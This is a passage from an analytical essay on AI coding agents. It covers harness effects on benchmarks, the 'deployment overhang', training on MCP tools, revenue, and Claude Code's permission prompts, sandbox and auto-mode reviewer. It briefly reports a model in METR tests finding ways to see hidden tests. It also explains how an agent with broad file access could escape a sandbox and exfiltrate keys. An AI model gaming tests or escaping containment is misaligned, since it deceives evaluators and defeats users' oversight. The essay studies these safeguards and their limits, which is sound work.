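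The gap of 44 points for GPT-5.4 is too large to dismiss in this way, and the records of the runs help explain it. In CORE-Agent, GPT-5.4 took its answer from a picture of a chart in 56% of runs, often after failing to run the paper's code. In Codex, it did so in 1% of runs. Across all the models, agents succeeded 95% of the time when they found and fixed the cause of an error, and 68% when they gave up on the original code and wrote their own. Agents made direct fixes far more often in Codex than in CORE-Agent. GPT-5.4 could do most of these tasks, but CORE-Agent led it to use worse methods.

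### Models of late 2026

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, November 2026) tested 12 models in five harnesses on 100 everyday jobs, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting records. The average score across models ranged from 42.9% in Claude Code to 45.2% in OpenClaw. The average across harnesses ranged from 18.8% for the weakest model to 62.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Several of the researchers maintain OpenClaw, but its lead over the next harness, Pi, was only a hundredth of a point.

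Some individual models were much more sensitive to the harness:

| Model | Claude Code | Codex | Pi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 63.0% | 60.0% | 61.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 41.9% | 37.4% | 35.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 55.4% | 64.7% | 65.3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 53.2% | 63.6% | 62.6% |
| Meta's Muse Wonder Full | 38.1% | 49.4% | 56.0% |

The two OpenAI models scored 9 to 10 points lower in Claude Code than in Codex, while Fable 5.2 and Sonnet 5.5 did slightly better in Claude Code. This is consistent with the idea that companies adapt their models and harnesses to each other, but the match is loose. Opus 5.5 scored 45.6% in Claude Code and 45.1% in Codex, and each of Anthropic's three models scored within 5 points of its Claude Code result in at least one other harness.

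A stronger model may also cope better with an unsuitable harness. On the 77 tasks of *EverydayBench* (2026), the small GPT-5.6 Luna solved 32.5% in Codex and 13.0% in Qwen Code. GPT-6 Sol solved 39.0% in Codex and 32.5% in Qwen Code, a difference of only five tasks. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) found that, across a wider collection of benchmarks, the gap between the best and worst models was 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst harnesses.

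### Why the experiments disagree

Harnesses matter more when a job produces more text than the context window can hold. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) tested a harness that shortens old results when space runs low. The harness brought large gains when space was tight but made little difference when the model had plenty of room. Many bug fixes fit easily in a modern context window, which may be why harnesses often tie on SWE-bench.

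Some of the largest gaps in scores come from how researchers connected a harness to the test. According to *Doc2Harness* (2026), one experiment found that the choice of harness moved scores by 27.4 points and the choice of model by 29.4. But Liu and Han note that one harness in that experiment scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. A harness can also break. In *When Agents Fail* (2026), more than a third of the runs in DeepSeek's own harness ended abnormally.

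Harnesses may also differ in the tools they give the model. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested five models on general questions that require web searches and file reading. On the harder questions, Opus 4.7 scored 28 points higher in its best harness than in its worst, excluding runs spoiled by a software fault. Part of the gap may come from the tools, because the simple loop had a web browser, while the two harnesses that planned before acting had a search tool and a text editor. Starace had predicted that better models would depend less on their harness, but the results did not support this.

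Grading can turn a small difference in habits into a large difference in scores. ShellBench's restaurant task required the agent to name the files behind its choice. Agents picked the right restaurant in 522 of 531 attempts, but only 152 attempts passed, and 331 failed only because they left out a source. GPT-6.1 Sol failed this way in eight of nine attempts in Codex and one of nine in OpenClaw. Codex made the model worse at citing files, which lowered its score for the whole task.

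Grading choices can affect a model's score more than the harness does. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in its simple loop, the model sometimes found ways to see the hidden tests. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports that the time horizon was 11.3 hours if those attempts counted as failures, and beyond the range METR considers reliable if they counted as successes.

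A harness also looks more important when the models are nearly equal. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that harnesses caused 7.8 times as much variance as models on 100 SWE-bench tasks. The variance between models was only 2.37, a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. The standard deviation between harnesses was about 4.3 points, in line with the gaps that other researchers found. If the experiment had included one much weaker model, the variance between models could easily have been the larger of the two.

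The number of attempts also complicates the answer, because extra attempts can make up for an unreliable harness. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) ran three models three times each on 36 AI research tasks. Switching harnesses never changed a model's best-of-three score by more than 0.035. But Kimi K2.7 Code's average score was 0.055 higher in its own company's harness than in Claude Code. A good harness can therefore make success more dependable without raising the best result a model can reach.

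The evidence suggests that Claude Code has a small effect on a model's ability. Strong models fix about as many bugs in a plain loop, and the large gains mostly come from replacing a harness that was hindering the model. In an April 2025 experiment, soon after the launch, METR found no major improvement when it ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Claude Code. These tests leave out the user, however. Claude Code could still help a programmer and a model do more together through its plans, interface and access to the programmer's files.

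### How long people let Claude Code work

A harness can increase the use of a model without improving the model. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. Anthropic calls this stretch a turn, although it can contain dozens of the round trips between model and harness that developers also call turns.

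The median stretch lasted about 45 seconds. Anthropic was more interested in the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one stretch in a thousand exceeds. It rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and early January 2026.

The length rose smoothly instead of jumping at each model release, so Anthropic argues that better models were not the only cause. It suggests that experienced users were trusting the agent with more ambitious work and that the product was improving. From this it concluded that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang".

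Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, and the average number of times a person stepped in fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Anthropic also released better models in those months, so the change could reflect greater ability as much as better use of existing ability.

The smooth curve is also weaker evidence than it looks. Anthropic plotted a seven-day average, and users move to a new model over days or weeks, so a sudden gain in ability could appear as a gradual rise. The longest stretches became shorter from mid-January, while the number of users doubled in about a month. Anthropic thinks the new users and the return to ordinary work after the holidays may explain the fall. Latent Space reports that their length recovered when Anthropic released Opus 4.6, which would link it to a model release.

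Time is also an imperfect measure of independence, because a faster model finishes the same job sooner and subagents shorten a job by splitting it up. The data, like Anthropic's later study of Claude Code sessions, exclude runs without a person.

METR estimated that Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic warns that this figure is not comparable with its own 45 minutes, so the difference between them does not measure the overhang. If a model finished a five-hour human job in 40 minutes, the job would count as five hours in METR's test and 40 minutes in Anthropic's, though no autonomy would be going unused. A 50% success rate is also a poor reason to leave an agent alone, so a programmer who checks on it every ten minutes may be judging its ability correctly.

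An overhang probably exists, because people take time to learn what a new tool can do and because Claude Code at the time asked for approval of each action by default. Its size is unknown. Measuring it would require giving similar users the same model with different amounts of freedom and comparing the mistakes as well as the finished work.

### Whether to use up an overhang early

Products like Claude Code shrink an overhang by making it easy to give a model longer jobs. People disagree about whether that makes the future safer. Suppose today's model can handle four-hour jobs alone but people allow it one hour, and next year's model will handle eight. If people move to four hours this year, next year's step is four hours. If they stay at one hour and then catch up all at once, the step is seven hours.

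Supporters of early use prefer the smaller steps. Agents then make their first serious mistakes while they are weaker and people are still watching closely, so companies can repair their safeguards before the stakes rise. A long wait could end abruptly if a competitor released an easier product, leaving everyone without practice. Supporters can also cite Cherny's argument for releasing Claude Code. Anthropic's study supports it, as the company says that tests before release could not have produced many of the study's findings.

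The first objection is that early use gives people an extra year with four-hour agents, and any harm during that year counts against it. The example also assumes that next year's model will be the same either way. If revenue and data from early use help companies build a model that can handle twelve hours instead of eight, the next step is from four hours to twelve. That eight-hour step is larger than the seven-hour step that early use was supposed to avoid.

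Delaying release can give companies time to build better defences, but they have less reason to build them for a product that hardly anyone uses. This favours early release. However, people who get used to catching the careless errors of weak agents may be poorly prepared for an agent that conceals what it is doing.

An overhang would be most dangerous if one harness could suddenly release a large reserve of hidden ability. The experiments with fixed models suggest that this reserve is small on software tasks, since a plain loop already gets most of what a strong model can do. The rest of the overhang is mainly trust and permission, which users seem to extend gradually. This weakens the claim that someone had to release a product like Claude Code early to prevent a sudden jump. Some danger remains, because a company can change a default setting for millions of people in one update.

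If Claude Code brought capable coding agents into ordinary use at most three months sooner, it gave people at most three extra months of practice with them and of exposure to their risks. Its effect would be larger if that earlier use also sped up the next generation of models.

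## How wide use of agents feeds back into stronger models

Wider use of agents can give developers more material to train on, bring in money for computing power, produce records of real work and speed up the companies' own research. Each of these leads to a better model only through several steps, and the evidence is usually weakest for the last step.

### Training on other people's tools

Models learn to use tools through practice. A developer needs some tools, tasks that require them and a way to tell whether an attempt worked. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects successful attempts, usually by a stronger model, and trains the new model to imitate them. In reinforcement learning, the new model makes its own attempts, an automatic check scores them, and training makes the model more likely to repeat the choices in the high-scoring attempts.

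MCP helps with the tools because every server lists its functions in the same format, with descriptions and inputs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains how a server can also act as a practice environment. One tool can run tests and return a score, and another can reset everything between attempts. For the online shop, a server could let a model edit the pricing code, report that eight of ten tests pass, and then restore the original code for the next attempt.

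The Chinese company Moonshot AI used MCP in this way within eight months of the protocol's launch. According to its technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), the company collected more than 3,000 real MCP tools from GitHub and had language models invent over 20,000 more. It used only the tools' descriptions. A simulator produced the results of each call, tracked changes and sometimes returned errors, and a model acting as judge kept the attempts that met written criteria. For programming tasks, Moonshot ran real code instead. It credits the whole collection with "significant improvements" in tool use, but only about one in eight of the tools came from MCP, and Moonshot gives no separate figure for their effect.

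Xu, Meza Soria and colleagues (2025), in *TOUCAN*, measured a gain from training models on records of agents using real servers. They started with about 2,800 MCP servers, kept the 871 they could reach over the web without a password or key, and dropped those with faulty tools, which left 495. Five models wrote tasks for these servers and three carried them out, producing 1.5 million trajectories, or step-by-step records of an agent's work. The researchers then fine-tuned older models from Alibaba's Qwen family on about 119,000 of the best examples. The largest, Qwen2.5-32B, rose from 61.7% to 70.5% on BFCL V3, a standard test of whether a model calls the right tools with the right inputs.

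Much of the gain came from learning when not to use tools. In a breakdown for the 14-billion-parameter model, examples of tasks that the available tools could not solve added 4.6 of the 7.4 points. Ordinary single-request examples added 2.5 points but lowered the model's score on simulated conversations with shop customers from 44.5% to 37.0%. The score recovered only after the researchers added longer conversations. They got realistic tool results from live servers, but they still had to design the training examples.

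### How much the real servers matter

In *Unlocking Implicit Experience*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether developers need real tools to make training examples. They took ordinary web pages that describe procedures, such as claiming back a hospital bill, and had a model invent tools for each one and write a conversation that used them. The tool definitions followed OpenAI's format, so the method did not use MCP. Training on 10,000 of these examples improved Qwen3-32B's score on the multi-turn section of BFCL V3 far more than training on 50,000 from Toucan. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to Toucan, because the researchers were testing their own method and used a different model to write their examples.

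*Agent World Model* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used MCP only to connect a model to 1,000 small applications, such as shops and travel services, each with a database and tools. Software generated the applications at a cost of about $57 per hundred. Training on roughly half of them raised an 8-billion-parameter model's BFCL V3 score by 12 points, with gains of 26.7 points on simple tasks and 1.1 on hard ones. On a separate test with real MCP servers, the model's success rate rose from 6.7% to 11.2%.

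A third use of the protocol saves engineering work. In *MCP-Universe RL*, a project at the software company Salesforce, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a training system that accepts any MCP server without extra connecting code. They used it to train OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b on bug fixing, web research and everyday office and shopping tasks, changing only the task descriptions. The model's success rate rose in all three areas, but it was measured on the training tasks, where models usually do better than on new ones.

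| Where the practice came from | Model | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 495 live MCP servers (Toucan) | Qwen2.5-32B | BFCL V3 | 61.7% | 70.5% |
| Toucan examples, in the later comparison | Qwen3-32B | BFCL V3, multi-turn | 28.4% | 35.0% |
| Web text, without MCP | Qwen3-32B | BFCL V3, multi-turn | 28.4% | 44.9% |
| Invented applications, reached through MCP | Qwen3-8B | BFCL V3 | 53.8% | 65.9% |
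| Real bug reports, with a shell reached through MCP | gpt-oss-20b | Success on training tasks | 11% | 43% |
| Hard web questions, with search through MCP | gpt-oss-20b | Success on training tasks | 22% | 52% |

Only the second and third rows allow a direct comparison between sources of data. The others show only that practice with tools improves small models, which is widely accepted. *MCP-Flow* (2025) also shows only this. Its small models, trained on data from six MCP marketplaces, chose and called tools better than much larger models.

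Later projects kept MCP's format but moved away from live servers. *WEFT* (Mao, He and colleagues, 2026) built its own servers from public documentation and had a model study failed attempts to decide whether the agent, the task or the checker was at fault. Three rounds of repairs raised the trained model's scores on three tests by 3.7 to 5.3 points, with the same tasks and number of attempts. In November 2026 the Institute of Foundation Models released K2-Horizon, a family of open models separate from Moonshot's similarly named ones. Its report, *K2-Horizon* (2026), describes searching an entire MCP directory for working tools and matching them to real occupations. The institute then simulated the tools' results, because live servers limit how often they can be called and tend to break under heavy use.

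The institute also trained on skills, which are folders of instructions in a format Anthropic developed while working on Claude Code. It collected 184,000 from public sites and kept about 12,000 that were complete and could run offline. A separate project started from about 400,000 records and built tasks around the skills, using them as descriptions of real work. Programmers wrote these files for their own agents, and another developer then used them to train its models.

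Gains from training on MCP tools are the most direct evidence that Anthropic's releases improved competitors' models. The main weakness of this evidence is that developers would probably have reached similar results without MCP, with a little more work. Researchers had collected more than 16,000 web interfaces for tool training in 2023, and by 2026 a model could write usable practice environments cheaply. Most of the measured gains also come from models with 35 billion parameters or fewer. Kimi K2, which has a trillion, shows that a developer near the frontier found MCP tools worth using, but not how much they helped.

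### Revenue and computing power

Claude Code's revenue has grown much faster than that of most software. Anthropic opened the product to the general public in May 2025. When the company raised $30 billion in February 2026, it said Claude Code's run-rate revenue (usually the latest month's sales multiplied by twelve) was above $2.5 billion and had more than doubled since the start of the year (quoted in Willison, 2026).

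| Date | Claude Code | All of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Under $1.25 billion | About $9 billion |
| February 2026 | Over $2.5 billion | $14 billion |
| April 2026 | | Over $30 billion |
| May 2026 | | Over $47 billion |
| June 2026 | Over $14 billion | |
| End of July 2026 | | Over $65 billion |
| 31 October 2026 | | About $81 billion |

Willison collected the company-wide figures up to May from Anthropic's announcements. Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) attributes the July figure to a person familiar with the matter. The June figure for Claude Code comes from Huxiu and is less reliable. If it is right, Claude Code's share of Anthropic's revenue grew from about 18% in February to between 20% and 30% in early summer.

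Anthropic told the US financial regulator that it had $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases at the end of October, nearly all for computing capacity and related infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). It expects to incur $451.6 billion of this by the end of 2030. That averages about $108 billion a year, more than its current annualized revenue run rate of $81 billion. Anthropic is therefore counting on revenue to keep growing, although it also warns in the filing that growth may slow sharply (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run Rate*).

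Revenue pays for some of this directly and attracts investment that pays for the rest. The February funding round valued Anthropic at $380 billion, and Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Code revenue doubled since Jan. 1* reports that the company would spend the money on research, product development and infrastructure.

Stronger models depend partly on how Anthropic divides its computing power between training and serving customers. A programmer who runs five agents all day uses far more computing power than someone who asks a chatbot a few questions. Growth in Claude Code could therefore leave less for training in the short run, even as its revenue pays for more later.

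Without Claude Code, AI companies would still have received much of this money. A programmer who used Claude through Cursor still brought Anthropic some income, and one who chose Codex paid OpenAI. If the whole market for coding agents had developed three months later, the upper end of the earlier estimate, the industry would have lost the most recent three months of sales up to any given date. For a product with Claude Code's revenue, that would have been at most about $0.6 billion by February 2026 and, using Huxiu's figure, $3.5 billion by June. Both sums are small beside the $30 billion that Anthropic raised in one round. Anthropic could have lost much more than the industry as a whole, since its rivals would have taken many of its customers.

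Claude Code's success probably encouraged rivals to spend more on coding agents, because it showed that programmers would pay well for them. This effect is hard to separate from the appeal of the market. Cognition was selling Devin before Anthropic released Claude Code, and OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had their own reasons to want programmers as customers.

### What companies can learn from users' sessions

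A coding session contains a real request, the steps the agent took and often a sign of whether they worked, which is much of what a developer needs to train a model. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, so there are many such sessions. Passing tests, saved changes and users' replies that a fix worked are all fairly reliable signs of success. Users' corrections could be even more valuable because they show where the agent went wrong.

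Consent limits which user data a company can train on. In August 2025 Anthropic began asking people with free and individual paid accounts whether it could train on their chats and Claude Code sessions, with the setting on by default. If they agreed, Anthropic could keep the data for up to five years. The change did not cover business customers or developers who pay for access through the API. OpenAI similarly trains on individuals' conversations unless they opt out, and excludes business data by default. The sessions available for training may therefore include fewer large professional projects, where agents have struggled most.

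A company can also learn from users without training on their transcripts, because totals across many sessions can show where its model is failing. In Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions, only 4% of novices' sessions that ran into trouble ended with firm evidence of success, compared with 15% of experts'. Novices gave up without writing any code in 19% of their failed or troubled sessions, and everyone else in 5–7%. A company could respond by building practice tasks with vague instructions for the model.

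Material that people publish themselves is easier to get. Toucan argues that server owners chose to post their descriptions on a public site, and offers to remove any owner's content on request. Programmers have shared whole coding sessions, and Anthropic took examples for its study from SWE-chat, a public collection of them. Any competitor can train on this material, but only Anthropic can see private Claude Code sessions.

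It is unclear how much wide use improves models. Most sessions in Anthropic's study left no hard evidence of success, and a user who says "thanks" may not have noticed a bug. Training on users' approval can also teach a model to please people instead of solving their problems. Synthetic environments avoid these problems because a program can check the result, and developers can make as many as they need. Usage data is probably most useful for showing developers which environments to make.

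### Coding agents in the companies' own research

AI companies employ many programmers, so a tool that speeds up programming should speed up AI research too. The research group Epoch AI looked for signs of this in the public code of OpenAI's Codex. It examined 7,524 changes accepted between April 2025 and June 2026, focusing on 41 people who could change the code directly. Three AI models estimated how long an experienced engineer would need to make each change without AI. Epoch took the middle estimate and added up each person's hours for each day.

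| Period | Working days in the sample | Days with at least 12 hours' worth of work | Days with at least 24 hours' worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| July–September 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| October–December 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| January–March 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| April–June 2026 | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

Nobody can do 24 hours of work in a day unaided, so the last column is hard to explain without AI. The starting figure of 2% is unreliable because it represents only two days, but the rise from the end of 2025 is clear. That rise began about eight months after OpenAI released Codex, which suggests that better models mattered more than the release of the tool.

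Epoch treats its results as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI an engineer would build less or something simpler. Someone who asks an agent for 3,000 lines of extra tests may not have wanted them enough to spend two days writing them. The three models' estimates are also rough, since the highest was 2.5 times the lowest for a typical change. If all three overestimated the work by the same factor throughout, the upward trend would remain. But if they give higher estimates for longer code, and agents write longer code than people do, that could explain part of the trend.

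Codex is also a harness, and a better harness adds little to a strong model's ability. Epoch's data show faster product development at an AI company, but they are weaker evidence that the research behind new models has sped up.

In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers. On average, they said Claude made them about 50% more productive and that 27% of the work they did with it would not otherwise have been done. At about that time, Amodei estimated the gain for the company as a whole at 5%. People may overrate their own gains, but both figures could also be roughly right, because programming is only part of research.

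Suppose programming takes up 30% of the time in a research project and agents make it twice as fast. The project then takes 85% as long, a speed-up of about 18%. Even if programming took no time, the project would still take 70% as long, a speed-up of about 43%. To go beyond that, agents would have to shorten the rest of the work, such as choosing experiments, interpreting results and waiting for computers to finish. A company with faster programmers and the same number of chips soon has more experiments than it can run, so further gains depend partly on having the revenue to buy more chips.

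Measures like these leave out work that never becomes code, such as discarding an idea and saving a month. They also leave out the time people later spend understanding or repairing what an agent wrote. None of them shows how much sooner a particular model came out because of agents.

The weakest part of this argument is the role of Claude Code's public release. Anthropic's engineers had the tool from November 2024 and could have kept benefiting from it without selling it. Releasing it could speed up other companies' research only if they used it or copied it, and OpenAI's engineers soon had Codex. Cherny argues that Anthropic learned from outside users, which gives the release some role in its research, but his argument is more about safety and product design than speed.

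### Which routes have the best evidence

This section starts with training material because researchers have published scores for models before and after training on MCP tools. Models from developers other than Anthropic improved, though MCP itself may only have made the training more convenient.

Money comes second. Anthropic's revenue and its spending on computing power are well documented, and computing power clearly matters to model training, but how much of that computing power Claude Code's sales paid for is unknown. Faster research comes third. Epoch's data show a large change in how much code people produce, but the evidence for an effect on new models comes from company estimates. Usage data comes last, because companies have described what they may train on but have not shown how much their models gained from it.

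Ranking the effects by likely size would give a different order. Revenue could easily matter more than all the MCP training data, and the effect of faster research could exceed both if agents come to run experiments as well as write code. The contribution of the MCP and Claude Code releases to all four effects is limited by how soon rivals would have produced something similar.

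## Permission prompts, sandboxes and users who switch them off

When Claude Code launched, its main safeguard was that it had to ask the user before changing a file, running a shell command or using the network. It could read files without asking. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes this as the simplest possible defence. The company expected it to work because most users were programmers, who can read a shell command and judge whether it is safe.

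While fixing the shop's failing test, the agent would have asked for permission before the first test run, before the edit and before the second test run. It would not have asked before searching the code or reading the price file. If the programmer had clicked "always allow" for the test command the first time, the last prompt would not have appeared.

A permission prompt prevents harm only if the user reads it and refuses. Within weeks of the launch, Anthropic saw signs of approval fatigue, with users paying less attention to each prompt as they saw more of them.

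### Bypass mode and the sandbox

Users who wanted no prompts could start Claude Code with the option `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, now known as bypass mode. In an early user guide, Anthropic suggested this for routine jobs such as fixing style errors. Anthropic also warned that the agent could lose data, damage the system or send private files to a stranger, and advised using the option only in a container without internet access.

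In October 2025 Anthropic added a sandbox, which enforces limits on the files and network addresses an agent can reach. The agent can run commands within those limits without asking, and the user gets a prompt only when it tries to go beyond them. Both test runs in the shop example would stay within the limits, because they use only the project's files and don't need the internet.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains why a sandbox has to restrict access to both files and the network. With open network access, an agent could send out the keys to the programmer's other machines. If it could change any file, it could alter the system to escape the sandbox and then use the network.

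Anthropic reports that the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%. It also published the code so other companies could inspect or reuse it. But users had to turn the sandbox on themselves, and it arrived about eight months after Claude Code launched, although Anthropic had noticed within weeks that users were tiring of the prompts.

The company took a firmer approach with Cowork, its agent for people who don't program, because an office worker can't be expected to judge a shell command. The first version of Cowork ran inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with access only to the folders the user had chosen.

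### Auto mode

In auto mode, a second model, rather than the user, approves actions that it classifies as safe. When it blocks an action, the agent usually looks for another way to do the job or asks the user for permission. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

Anthropic released auto mode as a research preview in late March 2026, according to its *Week 13 · March 23–27, 2026* (2026). It then made the mode available to more customers and within five months began making it the default.

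| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Claude Code asks before edits, shell commands and network use |
| October 2025 | Optional sandbox |
| Late March 2026 | Auto mode as a preview on the Team plan |
| May 2026 | Auto mode on the Pro plan |
| June 2026 | Auto mode for customers who reach Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft |
| July 2026 | Anthropic renames the ask-first mode from "default" to "Manual" |
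| 14 August 2026 | Auto mode becomes the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans |
| By late September 2026 | Auto mode is the normal starting mode for terminal and VS Code sessions on any plan |
| Late October 2026 | Planned start of auto mode as the default in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans |

The September change came with version 2.1.283, which was out by 28 September, when *Claude Code Modes Compared* (Aleinikov, 2026) described it. In early November Anthropic also changed the Claude Code feature that helps developers set up their own agents, so that new agents get automatic review of their built-in tools unless the developer opts out.

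Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, still recommended using auto mode in isolated environments because the reviewer could let some risky actions through. By August Anthropic was turning it on for people working on their own computers, explaining that it had spent several months testing whether auto mode was at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts.

Auto mode is one of six modes that Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* now lists:

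| Mode | What runs without asking | What Anthropic recommends it for |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | File reads in the project's folders | Sensitive work and unfamiliar code |
| Accept edits | Reads, file edits and simple commands such as copying a file | Code that the user is reviewing |
| Plan | Reads, and commands that the automatic reviewer accepts | Exploring code before changing it |
| Auto | Whatever the automatic reviewer accepts | Long tasks |
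| Don't ask | Reads and tools approved in advance, with a refusal for anything else | Unattended scripts |
| Bypass | Almost everything | Isolated containers and virtual machines only |

Bypass mode still has a few limits. For example, Claude Code normally asks before deleting certain critical folders, and it follows any rule the user has written that forbids a particular command.

### How often people say no

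Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts and reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting a job. Anthropic takes the difference as a sign that people think about plans but click through prompts by reflex.

The 97% figure alone is weak evidence of carelessness, because most commands are harmless and a careful user would also approve nearly all of them. In Anthropic's February 2026 study of agents that customers had built on its models, only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. In OpenAI's Codex agent, an automatic reviewer checks requests to leave the sandbox and approves about 99% of them, a higher share than people approve in Claude Code.

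Users also judge a plan on more than safety. A programmer might reject a safe plan to rewrite the shop's whole pricing system because a one-line repair would do. The 39% figure shows that people have opinions about how to do the work, but gives little evidence of whether they would notice a dangerous command.

Anthropic had earlier reported an approval rate of about 93%. People may have become less careful since then, or newer models may have proposed fewer commands worth refusing.

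### Rules that remove the prompts

Users' settings are stronger evidence that many people gave up on the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active terminal users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Anthropic found that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% had rules nearly as broad, though it is unclear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with a rule. The share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

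Many of the broad rules are riskier than they look. A programmer who is tired of approving Python scripts might allow any command that begins with "python", but the agent can write its own Python program that deletes files or sends them elsewhere. Auto mode ignores rules this broad, but they apply again when the user switches to another mode.

Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. Bypass mode removes almost every check, while stopping the prompts for the shop's test command removes very little protection, so the 62% can't be read as the share of people who switched the safeguard off.

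Users start 25% of interactive sessions in bypass mode. Because this figure counts sessions, a few heavy users could account for much of it, and some of the sessions may have run in containers, as Anthropic recommends. The share is still high for a setting whose original name included the word "dangerously".

CodeReport Global's *AI Coding Agent Permissions* (2026) describes a survey of 203 people who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one kind of action without a close look. Even a careful review of the finished code may not reveal that the agent ran a command that read a private file.

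### What experienced users do

A February 2026 Anthropic study found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with no manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was above 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic counts a whole stretch of work as one turn.

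Anthropic concludes that users supervise the agent differently as they gain experience. New users approve each action, so they rarely need to intervene. Experienced users let the agent work and stop it when something goes wrong. If so, oversight has fallen less than the rise in automatic approval suggests.

The reasons people gave for interrupting, as a model classified them from the sessions, fit this account only partly:

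| Why people interrupted | Share of interruptions |
|---|---|
| To supply missing technical information or correct the agent | 32% |
| The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| They had enough help to carry on alone | 7% |
| They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| They had changed what they wanted | 5% |

These people were mostly trying to get the work right. Some of their corrections may have prevented damage, but spotting a dangerous command was not a common reason for stepping in. An agent can also delete a folder before a person can press a key, so interrupting it often can't replace refusing the command beforehand. Even at 9%, more than nine in ten turns ran without interruption. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* interprets the same data as showing that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

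The comparison may reflect differences between users as well as growing experience. The study covered users who had signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it on 18 February 2026. Anyone who reached 750 sessions in that time averaged at least about five a day. These users may have wanted from the start an agent that ran by itself, and their harder jobs may have needed more corrections.

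Claude also stops on its own, and on complex tasks it asks for clarification more often than people interrupt it. About 11% of its pauses were to get approval or confirmation before acting. Anthropic considers these pauses a useful form of oversight, though it concedes that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

In agents that other companies build on Claude, human involvement also falls as tasks become harder. A person can check one edited line quickly, but hardly anyone wants to approve several hundred steps one at a time. Anthropic estimated that people were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper bounds, because the model that classified the calls sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

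### Planting a dangerous command

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company to find out whether people catch dangerous requests. The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew that the research company was evaluating them, but not what it was measuring. At some point in each session, a permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approval did no damage.

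The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. From these totals and the number of cases where the two disagreed, it is possible to work out the full result:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

People therefore added very little to auto mode. If both had reviewed every command, they would have stopped 943 instead of 937.

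Testers also stopped a smaller share of the dangerous commands as they saw more prompts, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is good evidence of approval fatigue, but fatigue explains only part of the result, since testers missed about 83% of the commands even early in a session.

One likely reason is that the code did not belong to the testers, nothing they approved could hurt them, and they were being paid to get through a session. A programmer working on a live customer database has much more to lose from a careless click, so the study may understate how well people protect their own systems, although it can't show by how much.

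The study also has no group of careful reviewers. Anthropic could have told some testers to watch for dangerous commands, or recruited security engineers to review the same prompts. Without such a group, the study supports only the claim that auto mode beats an inattentive person.

A reviewer can also err by blocking harmless commands, and Anthropic's summary of the study has no figure for these false alarms. A reviewer that refused every command would have scored 100% in this test but been useless. The payroll company Gusto found that about 10% of its session transcripts from mid-May 2026 included a block. Its staff considered the blocks sensible, but nobody appears to have checked each one against a neutral standard.

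Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepted the main finding, agreeing that confirmation fatigue is real and that asking people to click OK every few steps won't produce safe behaviour. But he noted that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have gone through, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results on prompt injection.

The remaining 11% matters more if auto mode leads people to give agents far more work. Testers let through 910 dangerous commands, and auto mode let through 116, about an eighth as many. If agents in auto mode proposed eight times as many dangerous commands, the gain would disappear. Use of agents probably hasn't grown by that much. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default, but mostly because auto mode removes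 the prompts within a job. Users at Team and Enterprise customers that adopted auto mode submitted about 25% more code changes, though they may have been unusually productive to begin with.

### Harm in real sessions

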